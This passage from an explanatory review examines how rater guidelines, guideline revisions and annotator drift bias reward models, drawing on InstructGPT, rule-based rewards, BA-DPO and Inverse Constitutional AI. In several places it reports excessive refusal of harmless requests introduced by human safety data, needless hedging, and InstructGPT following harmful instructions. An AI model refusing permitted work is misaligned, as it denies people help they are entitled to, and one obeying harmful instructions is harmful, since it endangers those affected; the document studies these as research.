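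Counting pairs can also understate the influence of an old batch. Pairs whose answers differ greatly in length carry more information about the length weight, so they affect the average more. If the answers in the old pairs differed in length by two standard deviations and those in the new pairs by one, the pooled weight would be about +0.3 instead of +0.16. This could easily happen, because developers often collect later batches from a newer model whose answers may be more alike.

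The two sets of ratings also look like noise when a developer tests the reward model. On the equal-quality pairs in the table, a model that always picks the longer answer agrees with 54% of the labels. A model that was given each rater's guideline version, and picked the longer answer for the old version and the shorter one for the new, would agree with 58%. A developer who saw only the 54% might blame careless raters, although every rater had followed the instructions.

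### When the prompts change too

The single average weight holds only if both batches contain the same kinds of prompts. Suppose the old ratings are all about health and the new ones are all about programming. A reward model receives the prompt as well as the answer, so it can learn a weight of +0.4 for health questions and −0.2 for programming questions. The developer wanted the warning against padding to apply everywhere, but health answers remain as padded as before.

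The usual checks would probably miss this. The length weight averaged over all prompts is still +0.16, the same as when the model learns one rule for everything. Accuracy on held-out pairs even improves, from 54% to 58% in the example, because the model now predicts each batch correctly. To find the problem, a developer would have to measure the length weight separately for each kind of prompt and then work out whether the difference came from the guidelines or from the subject, since people might want longer answers about health.

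InstructGPT's labelers may have judged different kinds of prompts under different versions of the labeling instructions. For the earliest models, OpenAI asked labelers to write the prompts themselves, because people seldom sent prompts phrased as instructions to the regular GPT-3 models. Later prompts came from customers. Labelers wrote 6,623 of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model, and customers wrote the rest. The paper doesn't report which version of the labeling instructions applied to which prompts. If labelers judged most of their own group's prompts under earlier versions, the reward model could have learned one standard for those prompts and another for customers' prompts.

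### InstructGPT's two sets of priorities

For the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first in the training ratings, then revised the instructions to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They explain that the second order reflected "what we really care about". They didn't use it for training because they would first have had to decide when a model should refuse a request, and they left that for later work.

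OpenAI therefore trained the model towards one standard and tested it against another. The training data followed a single standard, but by OpenAI's own account the reward model learned the wrong priority wherever helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness. InstructGPT's behaviour fits this, since it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size when told to be as biased as possible. Ouyang and colleagues call its tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation.

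Even so, in 85% of comparisons under the new priorities, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. One likely reason is that the order of priorities matters only when they conflict. Labelers marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, so on most prompts a helpful answer was probably also harmless. Helpfulness could still conflict with truthfulness on those prompts, for instance when a useful answer contains a small mistake. Changing the test instructions has a larger effect when one of the models often shows the fault they address, as Anthropic's evasive assistant did.

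OpenAI also changed what it asked labelers to record. At first, they marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the output denigrated a protected group or contained violent content. Early and later rates of harmful outputs are therefore not comparable, even if the same people did the labeling. OpenAI also added and removed some questions about prompts, so labelers recorded whether the user's intent was unclear for the test prompts but not for the training prompts.

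Changes like these make it harder to trace a model's behaviour to a rule. When asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately, and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. This is one of the few cases where a developer has linked an unwanted habit to a specific instruction. But the published excerpt of the final evaluation instructions contains no such rule, and its example about Hillary Clinton favours a firm answer. If the rule applied to only some of the training ratings, its influence would depend on how many, which Ouyang and colleagues don't report.

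### Bringing old labels up to date

A small medical dataset gives a fuller record of rules that changed during labelling. Dao, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *PrionNER*, had two annotators mark medical terms in 317 abstracts about prion diseases, a group of rare and fatal brain disorders. The annotators wrote the first guidelines after a pilot with 20 abstracts, then refined them while labelling the 247 abstracts in the training set. The researchers list seven early practices that they later changed, including these four:

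| Text in the abstract | Early practice | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| "brain" | No label | Anatomical location |
| "died", "death" | No label | Complication |
| FLAIR and other types of MRI sequence | Imaging test | Imaging sequence |
| "sensitivity of 61%" | Label the whole phrase | Label only "61%" |

The early practices were all reasonable. An annotator might leave out "brain", for example, because it conveys little in an article about brain disease. But if the rule had changed halfway through and the early labels had stayed, "brain" would have been labelled in about half of its appearances in the data. A model trained on that data would have averaged the two rules, as with the length weights, and learned to label the word with a probability of roughly 50%, which is wrong under both.

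Dao and colleagues avoided this by going back and applying their later decisions to the training set. They made those decisions after refining the guidelines, when both annotators independently labelled another 70 abstracts and settled their disagreements. This works well for a rule about particular words, because anyone can search 247 abstracts for "brain". A new rule about caution would be much harder to apply to old preference pairs, because someone would have to reread both answers and compare them again.

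The dataset's agreement score doesn't show how large the early inconsistencies were. The two annotators' labels matched with an F1 score of 81.8, which counts a match only when both chose the same words and the same label. They produced these labels after the guidelines had been refined, so the score measures how consistently they applied the refined guidelines. The researchers didn't keep separate early versions of each annotator's work and therefore reported no formal comparison. A project that expects to revise its guidelines could keep each annotator's early labels and also collect a bridging sample, a set of items labelled under both versions of the guidelines.

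### Ratings that shift without a revision

Ratings can differ between batches even when the guidelines stay the same. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students, all native Setswana speakers, as they labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. After training on 65 tweets, the students labelled seven batches of 500. The paper reports no change to the instructions during that time.

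Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. In this version of kappa, chance agreement depends only on the number of labels, so two annotators chose the same label about 94% of the time in the first batch and about 68% in the last. The sharpest fall came between the fourth and fifth batches. Most disagreements were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral, which is often unclear in indirect or ironic political comments.

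The delay between annotators was the strongest predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day passed between the first and the last. Neither tweet length nor labelling speed made much difference. Two of the annotators also more and more often gave long runs of the same label, which suggests they were paying less attention.

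The delay may not have caused the disagreement. Later batches took longer to finish and coincided with tests and deadlines at the students' university, so tiredness could explain both the delay and the disagreement. Three people who label a tweet within the same minute may also be working together, perhaps side by side, which might partly explain their near-perfect agreement. The agreement scores don't measure whether the average share of negative labels changed, and such a change would matter more for a reward model.

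In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) measured how often annotators gave a particular label. Two of the researchers judged 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers, in two batches on different days, without knowing which papers they came from. Their instructions were to mark a use as annoying if it annoyed them for any reason. To check for drift, the researchers showed each annotator 80 of the items again without telling them.

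The annotators gave the same label to 76% and 84% of these repeats. The first annotator's changes to and from "annoying" were balanced, with three in one direction and four in the other. This annotator found 11.5% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 11.6% in the second. The other annotator's rate was flat within each batch but rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between them.

The hidden repeats couldn't have revealed that jump, because the researchers repeated items only within each batch. The cause of the jump is uncertain. The second batch contained a larger share of recent papers, the annotators had by then seen an analysis of the first batch, and the upward trend over the second annotator's whole set of labels was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). But a developer who had revised the guidelines between the two batches might easily have concluded that the new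 wording nearly doubled the rate.

In a later session with other papers from 2026, the first annotator's rate rose to 17.9% and the second's fell to 5.0%. When annotators drift in opposite directions, the drift is at least partly independent error, unlike the effect of a new rule in the guidelines. But some unplanned shifts can affect all raters, as when the Setswana annotators faced the same university deadlines.

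Shuffling protects some comparisons from drift. Zamaraeva and colleagues mixed old and recent papers within each batch, so a rater in a stricter mood judged both kinds more strictly. They consider the difference between the two rates more reliable than either rate alone. If a developer finishes one type of prompt before starting the next, any drift looks like a difference between the types.

### Changing a policy without collecting every rating again

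Mu and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make safety policies easier to update by keeping them out of the human ratings. They train a reward model only on judgments of helpfulness, from conversations that contain no unsafe requests. A separate set of written rules, which they call rule-based rewards, covers safety. The method has four steps:

1. **Write the policy.** Researchers decide which requests count as unsafe, and whether the model should refuse briefly, refuse with more sympathy, or comply.
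2. **Break it into statements.** Each statement is either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". Rules then define which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable.
3. **Score the statements.** An AI judge estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer.
4. **Fit the weights.** A language model writes answers whose rank under the policy is known in advance, and a simple linear model learns weights that put them in the right order.

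During training, the score from the rules is added to the score from the reward model:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is usually the probability that statement $i$ is true and $w_i$ is its weight. When the policy changes, researchers edit the statements and rules, generate new example answers, fit the weights again and retrain the model. They can keep all the helpfulness ratings. The method still needs some human labels, but far fewer than usual. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the judge's prompts, whereas an earlier rule-based system called Sparrow used more than 14,000 annotated conversations.

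Mu and colleagues designed the method for unsafe requests, but the painkiller question can illustrate a change of policy. Suppose the helpfulness model scores answer A at 1.0 and answer B at 1.4, and only B advises seeing a doctor. Under the old policy, this advice has a weight of 0.6, so B wins by 2.0 to 1.0. The new policy discourages the advice on simple questions and changes the weight to −0.6. B's total falls to 0.8, and A wins without any new human ratings.

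The example also shows that the effects of old guidelines can remain in the helpfulness ratings, which give answer B its lead of 0.4. If raters gave it that lead because their guidelines stressed completeness, the new policy outweighs their bias without removing it. With a new weight of −0.3, answer B would still win 1.1 to 1.0.

In OpenAI's tests, the rule-based model scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that combines safety with usefulness. A model trained on human safety ratings scored 91.7, and one trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8. The rule-based model was about as safe as the one trained on human ratings but refused far fewer harmless requests. It beat the helpful-only model by only 1.3 points, so much of its advantage over human feedback came from avoiding the excessive caution that the human safety data introduced.

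The method depends heavily on the judge. Judge models of four sizes averaged 44%, 68%, 75% and 94% accuracy on the hand-labelled statements, so the smallest did worse than random guessing between true and false. The policy must also be precise enough to break into such statements. This is easier for "contains a short apology" than for whether an answer is too cautious, because the people writing the policy may not discover their own criteria for caution until they have judged some answers.

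A mistake in the rules still affects every answer in the same direction. The hand-labelled answers can show that the judge has misread a statement, but the researchers who wrote the statements also supplied the labels, so the labels would not expose a bad rule. The F1 scores compare methods under a single policy, so they don't show how much an old policy still influences a model after a change.

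## How can a bias that comes from the guidelines be detected and corrected?

Developers often test a trained model on raters who had no part in its training. This shows whether the model has learned the tastes of a few individuals, but it can't reveal a bias that the new raters pick up from the same guidelines.

### InstructGPT's test with new raters

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set of contractors from the same suppliers, without the usual screening test. The new raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original raters. Both sets preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about equally often. The researchers also split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. The researchers concluded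 that InstructGPT wasn't simply overfitting to the preferences of its training raters.

That is a fair conclusion about personal tastes. If the reward model had mostly learned the quirks of particular raters, its accuracy would have fallen by much more than 2.8 points. The new raters also didn't have to agree with OpenAI's researchers to be hired, so screening for like-minded people probably doesn't explain the preference for InstructGPT.

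However, the paper mentions no separate instructions for the new raters, and all five groups had worked from OpenAI's guidelines, so any influence they had probably affected both sides of each comparison. Suppose guidelines lead raters to choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model that always scores the longer answer higher will match 60% of the choices made by the raters it learned from and by anyone else who follows the same guidelines. It will match only 45% of the choices made by users who would pick the longer answer 45% of the time, and InstructGPT's test included no group like these users.

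Routine quality control can also miss a bias that comes from the guidelines. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual process. Several annotators label the same documents in a pilot, and the team measures their agreement and rewrites the guidelines to resolve ambiguities. People who join later practise on items with approved labels. If they do badly, the team retrains them or, preferably, refines the guidelines again. These steps make the rules easier to apply consistently, but they wouldn't reveal that a clear rule requires too many warnings, because the approved labels follow that rule too.

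Asking more people to check a label can create false confidence. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, give the example of a rater who wrongly prefers the longer of two answers, and reviewers who approve the choice because they also favour length. They prove that if a method treats each approval as independent evidence, its confidence in a wrong label can grow arbitrarily high.

Suppose 70% of labels are right, and reviewers approve 80% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. If reviewers' errors are independent, five approvals raise the probability that a label is right from 70% to 99.7%. Now suppose half of the wrong labels come from a bias that the reviewers share, so they approve those 80% of the time too. Five approvals then raise the probability to only about 82%, and more approvals barely increase it.

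Yang and colleagues' system, JABER, considers both explanations and can request a fresh label when another approval would not distinguish between them. In their experiments, it reduced the expected loss from errors and checking costs by an average of 4.65% compared with a system that tracked correctness and bias separately. The gain is modest, and the proof that JABER chooses the best action assumes that the developer already knows how the bias affects each kind of check. A fresh label could expose a guideline bias only if it came from someone who doesn't follow the same guidelines.

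### What one set of ratings can reveal

If a dataset records who made each rating, a developer can at least separate shared tastes from personal ones. Movva and colleagues did this for Community Alignment by giving each rater $a$ a personal weight $\beta_a$ on a feature:

$$P_a(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta_a z + \gamma \ell)}}, \qquad \beta_a \sim N(\beta, \tau^2)$$

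Here $z$ is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the data. The personal weights follow a normal distribution. Its mean $\beta$ is the shared taste, and its standard deviation $\tau$ measures how much raters differ.

Raters differed most on whether they preferred paragraphs to lists, with a spread of 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature. Given that spread, the researchers' estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs implies a mean weight of about −0.38. When a model could learn a rater's personal weight on this feature from up to 16 conversations, it predicted that rater's other choices slightly better.

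The mean measures how strongly these raters favour lists as a group, but it doesn't identify the cause. They had no rule about lists, so the cause must be their own taste or some other quality that lists tend to have. Raters who followed a rule in favour of lists could have produced the same mean. The spread is a weak clue to the cause. A clear rule should affect all raters similarly and leave little variation, but a taste that nearly everyone has would do the same, and a vague rule might increase the variation.

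A shared weight can also mislead developers about what raters disliked. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A developer who saw only the statistic might have looked for a rule against sustainability that didn't exist. The reward model could still learn to mark down answers that emphasize sustainability, even where it is relevant.

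Comparing two datasets helps detect bias from the guidelines only if the answers being rated are comparable. PRISM and Community Alignment both told raters to start "values-guided" conversations, yet their ratings measured different preferences. PRISM's answers often differed in whether they engaged with a controversial topic at all. Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as whether they recommended practical steps or a change of mindset. This is probably because PRISM collected answers from 21 models, while a single model wrote Community Alignment's deliberately varied answers.

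If every answer about painkillers in a dataset includes a warning, the ratings can't show whether the guidelines made raters overvalue warnings. If two projects use different guidelines and different sources of answers, either difference could explain a gap between their ratings.

### Can an algorithm remove a bias that every rater shares?

Ferrara and colleagues' method, BA-DPO, adds a bias parameter for each rater to ordinary DPO, so training can attribute part of a vote to the rater's bias instead of the answer's quality. The developer has to name in advance the feature they suspect of biasing raters.

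To test the method on a known bias, the researchers added a signature to every answer in a public dataset. They then simulated 60 raters who, on average, favoured names associated with women and with Black people. Ordinary DPO raised a small model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 50% to 96%, compared with about 55% under BA-DPO. Across both kinds of name and two models, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift that DPO caused. On MultiPref, which used real raters, it removed about half of the extra length.

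This is consistent with the proof that votes can't separate a shared bias from quality, because BA-DPO gets the missing information from an assumption. By default, it assumes that the starting model already uses the feature at the right rate. That assumption held by design in the test with signatures, where the starting model used each group of names about equally often. For length, however, the right value is unknown. The MultiPref starting model had also learned from the answers that most raters chose, so its answers may already have been too long before BA-DPO began.

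A developer can set a target rate instead, but Ferrara and colleagues say that this is a normative choice that the labels don't determine. They also suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased. When the bias comes from guidelines, the closest equivalent is a group of people who haven't read them.

Suppose answers with warnings win 65% of comparisons with otherwise similar answers among raters who follow the guidelines, and 55% among raters who don't. The log-odds are 0.62 and 0.20, so the guidelines account for the difference of 0.42. A developer could hold the bias parameter at that value. The remaining 0.20 might reflect real merit or a taste that both groups share.

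### Fatigue and distress as rival causes

Raters share working conditions as well as guidelines. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that distressing material, high workloads and insecure contracts could shift a whole workforce's judgments in one direction. Their main prediction is that strained raters will favour answers that immediately validate a user's feelings and are slow to move on to advice. The effect is a hypothesis, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not preference rating. But if it exists, it would look much like a guideline bias, and held-out ratings from the same workforce wouldn't expose it.

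The timing of a shift in ratings can help show whether it comes from the guidelines or from raters' fatigue or distress. A new rule should cause a jump when it takes effect, among raters who have just started work as well as those at the end of a long session. Fatigue should build up during a session, and distress should follow a run of upsetting prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for these patterns of fatigue and distress while controlling for changes to the rubric. A developer who suspects the guidelines would look for the effects of rubric changes while controlling for workload and content.

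If a company introduces new guidelines along with a new model or a new supplier of raters, the timing of a change in ratings can't show by itself whether the guidelines caused it. Randomly assigning the old and new guidelines to raters who work the same shifts is more reliable, because both groups should be equally tired.

### Comparisons that isolate the guidelines

The randomized experiment by Kern and colleagues on hate speech labels is a good template for testing guidelines for rating AI answers. A developer would randomly give each rater one of two versions of the guidelines, keep the answer pairs, the software and the on-screen question the same, and train a model on each set of ratings.

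Changing one rule is more informative than changing the whole document. For example, one group of raters could use OpenAssistant's guidelines as written, and another could use a copy without the rule on warnings. If the first group chose answers with warnings more often, the rule would be the likely cause. If the two documents were entirely different, the comparison would show the combined effect of all the differences but not which rule to edit.

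Comparing raters who use the full guidelines with raters given minimal instructions, such as "choose the answer you would rather receive", measures the effect of the guidelines as a whole. But the second group's choices aren't necessarily closer to the target. Suppose the target is medical safety, and raters prefer the four-paragraph painkiller answer 70% of the time with full guidelines and 50% of the time with minimal instructions. The guidelines have made the ratings better if doctors prefer that answer 68% of the time, but worse if doctors prefer it only 45% of the time. The experiment therefore needs a third set of judgments that suits the target, such as doctors' judgments of safety or users' judgments of tone.

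When guidelines change partway through a project, a bridging sample serves the same purpose. The developer takes a random sample of the old pairs and has one group rate them under the old version and another group under the new one. Reusing the original ratings for the old version would require fewer new ratings, but it would mix the effect of the revision with any drift since then. The groups must be separate because someone who has learned a new rule can't reliably ignore it.

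### How large should a bridging sample be?

Suppose the developer wants to know how a revision changes the win rate of longer answers. Let $f$ be the share of labels that differ between the two versions, and $d$ the net change in the win rate. With $n$ pairs, the standard error of the change is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{f - d^2}{n}}$$

If 20% of labels flip and the net change is small, 320 pairs give a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. For example, if 13% of labels switch to the longer answer and 7% switch away from it, the longer answer's win rate rises by 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 11. That interval is narrow enough to show the direction of the effect but too wide to estimate its size precisely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift, the amount that nearly doubled answer length in the earlier calculation, a study would need about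 630 pairs.

The 20% may be too low. InstructGPT's original raters disagreed 27% of the time with no deliberate difference in their instructions. With one rater per pair under each version, at least 27% of labels would probably differ, and the same precision would take about 440 pairs. A high flip rate doesn't by itself indicate a bias, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the net change.

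The number of raters can matter more than the number of pairs. Suppose people's rates of choosing longer answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With ten raters in each group, this variation alone would give the difference between the groups' average rates a standard error of about 4.5 points, however many pairs they rated. With 50 in each group, the standard error would fall to 2 points.

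The pairs also have to differ in the feature of interest. If a rule might affect medical and programming questions differently, each subject needs its own sample of several hundred pairs.

### Rewriting the guidelines

Once a developer knows which rule causes the bias, the obvious correction is to rewrite it. For example, OpenAssistant's guidelines could penalize a needless warning as explicitly as a missing one. Mu and colleagues describe such a rule for requests that a model should refuse. A refusal with a short apology and a statement that the model can't help scores 7. Raters deduct a point for each undesirable quality, such as judgmental language, and give any refusal with disallowed content the lowest score, 1.

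A similar rule could deduct a point for every unnecessary paragraph, so the score would keep falling as padding increased. Ryu and colleagues tested sentence-by-sentence scoring, which uses the same principle, and it worked well. But their judges were AI models, and Mu and colleagues offer their rule as an illustration and did not test it against a looser one. Counting faults also takes raters longer, and they need examples of what counts as unnecessary. A penalty on padding could still cause reward bias substitution, for instance by making models more confident.

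An easier correction is to vary the examples in the guidelines. They could show a short answer beating a long one and a long answer beating a short one, or one warning that raises an answer's score and another that lowers it. However, Parmar and colleagues' evidence that examples influence people comes from question writers, and raters may respond differently.

A change to the guidelines is easier to assess if teams store each label with the version of the guidelines used to make it. *Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation* (2021), a set of standards for labelling projects, gives its top grade to instructions with semantic versioning, where the version number indicates how large a change is, and a lower grade to those with a simple timestamp and a change log. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a study of data annotation for self-driving cars, recommends version control so that teams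 avoid outdated instructions and can audit their data later.

*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) distinguishes updates from modifications. An update clarifies a rule or adds an example consistent with it, and should leave earlier labels valid. A modification changes or contradicts a rule, so earlier labels may become invalid. But Parmar and colleagues' results suggest that adding an example could change people's work without contradicting any rule, so it is safer to record a new version for both kinds of change.

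*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) goes further and proposes recording which guidelines apply to each item. If raters had noted every pair in which the rule on warnings mattered, a developer who later dropped that rule could start by re-rating only those pairs. Storing a version number takes almost no effort, while identifying the relevant rules takes time on every item. None of these sources shows that this record-keeping reduces bias, but without it a developer can't easily compare ratings made under different versions.

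### Relabelling old data

The *Text Annotation Handbook* (2023) advises that a project has to correct all earlier labels after a late change to the guidelines. For a dataset with tens of thousands of preference pairs, this could mean paying for most of the work twice. A bridging sample can reduce the cost by showing which kinds of pairs the revision affects. For example, if the revision changes only medical labels, the developer can keep the earlier programming labels.

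Movva and colleagues made their reward model much safer by reversing just 1,000 LMArena votes against refusals, with no measurable loss in mathematics or following instructions. Correcting votes in this way also changed LMArena's ranking of chatbots. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 Elo points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

This correction needed no new human ratings because it was clear which answers should have won. To correct for length or caution, a developer would usually need people to compare the affected pairs again under the revised guidelines. Reversing every vote for a longer answer, for example, would also reverse many correct judgments.

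### Inferring the rules behind the ratings

A developer who does not know which rule to suspect can infer possible rules from the ratings, using the method in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024). A language model looks at individual preference pairs and proposes principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method merges similar principles, has a language model apply each one to the pairs, and keeps those that best reproduce the original choices.

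To look for biases, the researchers generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs and tested the suspicious ones on about 13,000 pairs. The table shows how often each principle matched the votes in two of the datasets, and the share of pairs it applied to. Chatbot Arena is the former name of LMArena.

| Choose the answer that... | Chatbot Arena: match | Applies to | PRISM: match | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
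| is overly lengthy | 57.1% | 97.1% | 57.7% | 96.9% |
| has a numbered list | 62.3% | 45.5% | 71.6% | 17.7% |
| takes a definitive stance without nuance | 57.1% | 11.4% | 49.1% | 31.2% |
| is overly general and vague | 26.8% | 9.6% | 26.1% | 23.1% |
| puts neutrality before information | 40.8% | 10.2% | 58.0% | 46.2% |

Chance would give a 50% match, so raters in both datasets tended to choose the longer answer and reject the vaguer one. They differed on neutrality, but that could be because the answers came from different sources.

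A developer could compare such a list with the guidelines. If "choose the overly lengthy answer" fits the ratings but isn't in the guidelines, it may be a side effect of another rule or a preference raters already had. If a principle appears in both, raters may have followed the rule or already agreed with it before reading it. It would help to run the method separately on ratings made under two randomly assigned versions of the guidelines, since differences between the two lists should reflect the guidelines.

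The method needs no new ratings and can work with little data. In one test, the researchers reversed the human choices in a dataset and inferred principles from only 65 pairs. With these principles, GPT-4o, the AI judge, agreed with 66% of the reversed choices on new pairs, compared with 27% without them. The principles therefore captured preferences opposite to the judge's own.

The principles didn't improve GPT-4o's agreement with the raters' original choices, because it already tended to choose as the raters did. A principle is therefore harder to verify when the AI judge has the same bias as the raters. Findeis and colleagues also acknowledge that different lists of principles may explain the same ratings equally well, and that a principle's match with the ratings doesn't prove that raters used it. A developer would still need a randomized comparison before attributing the bias to the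 guidelines.
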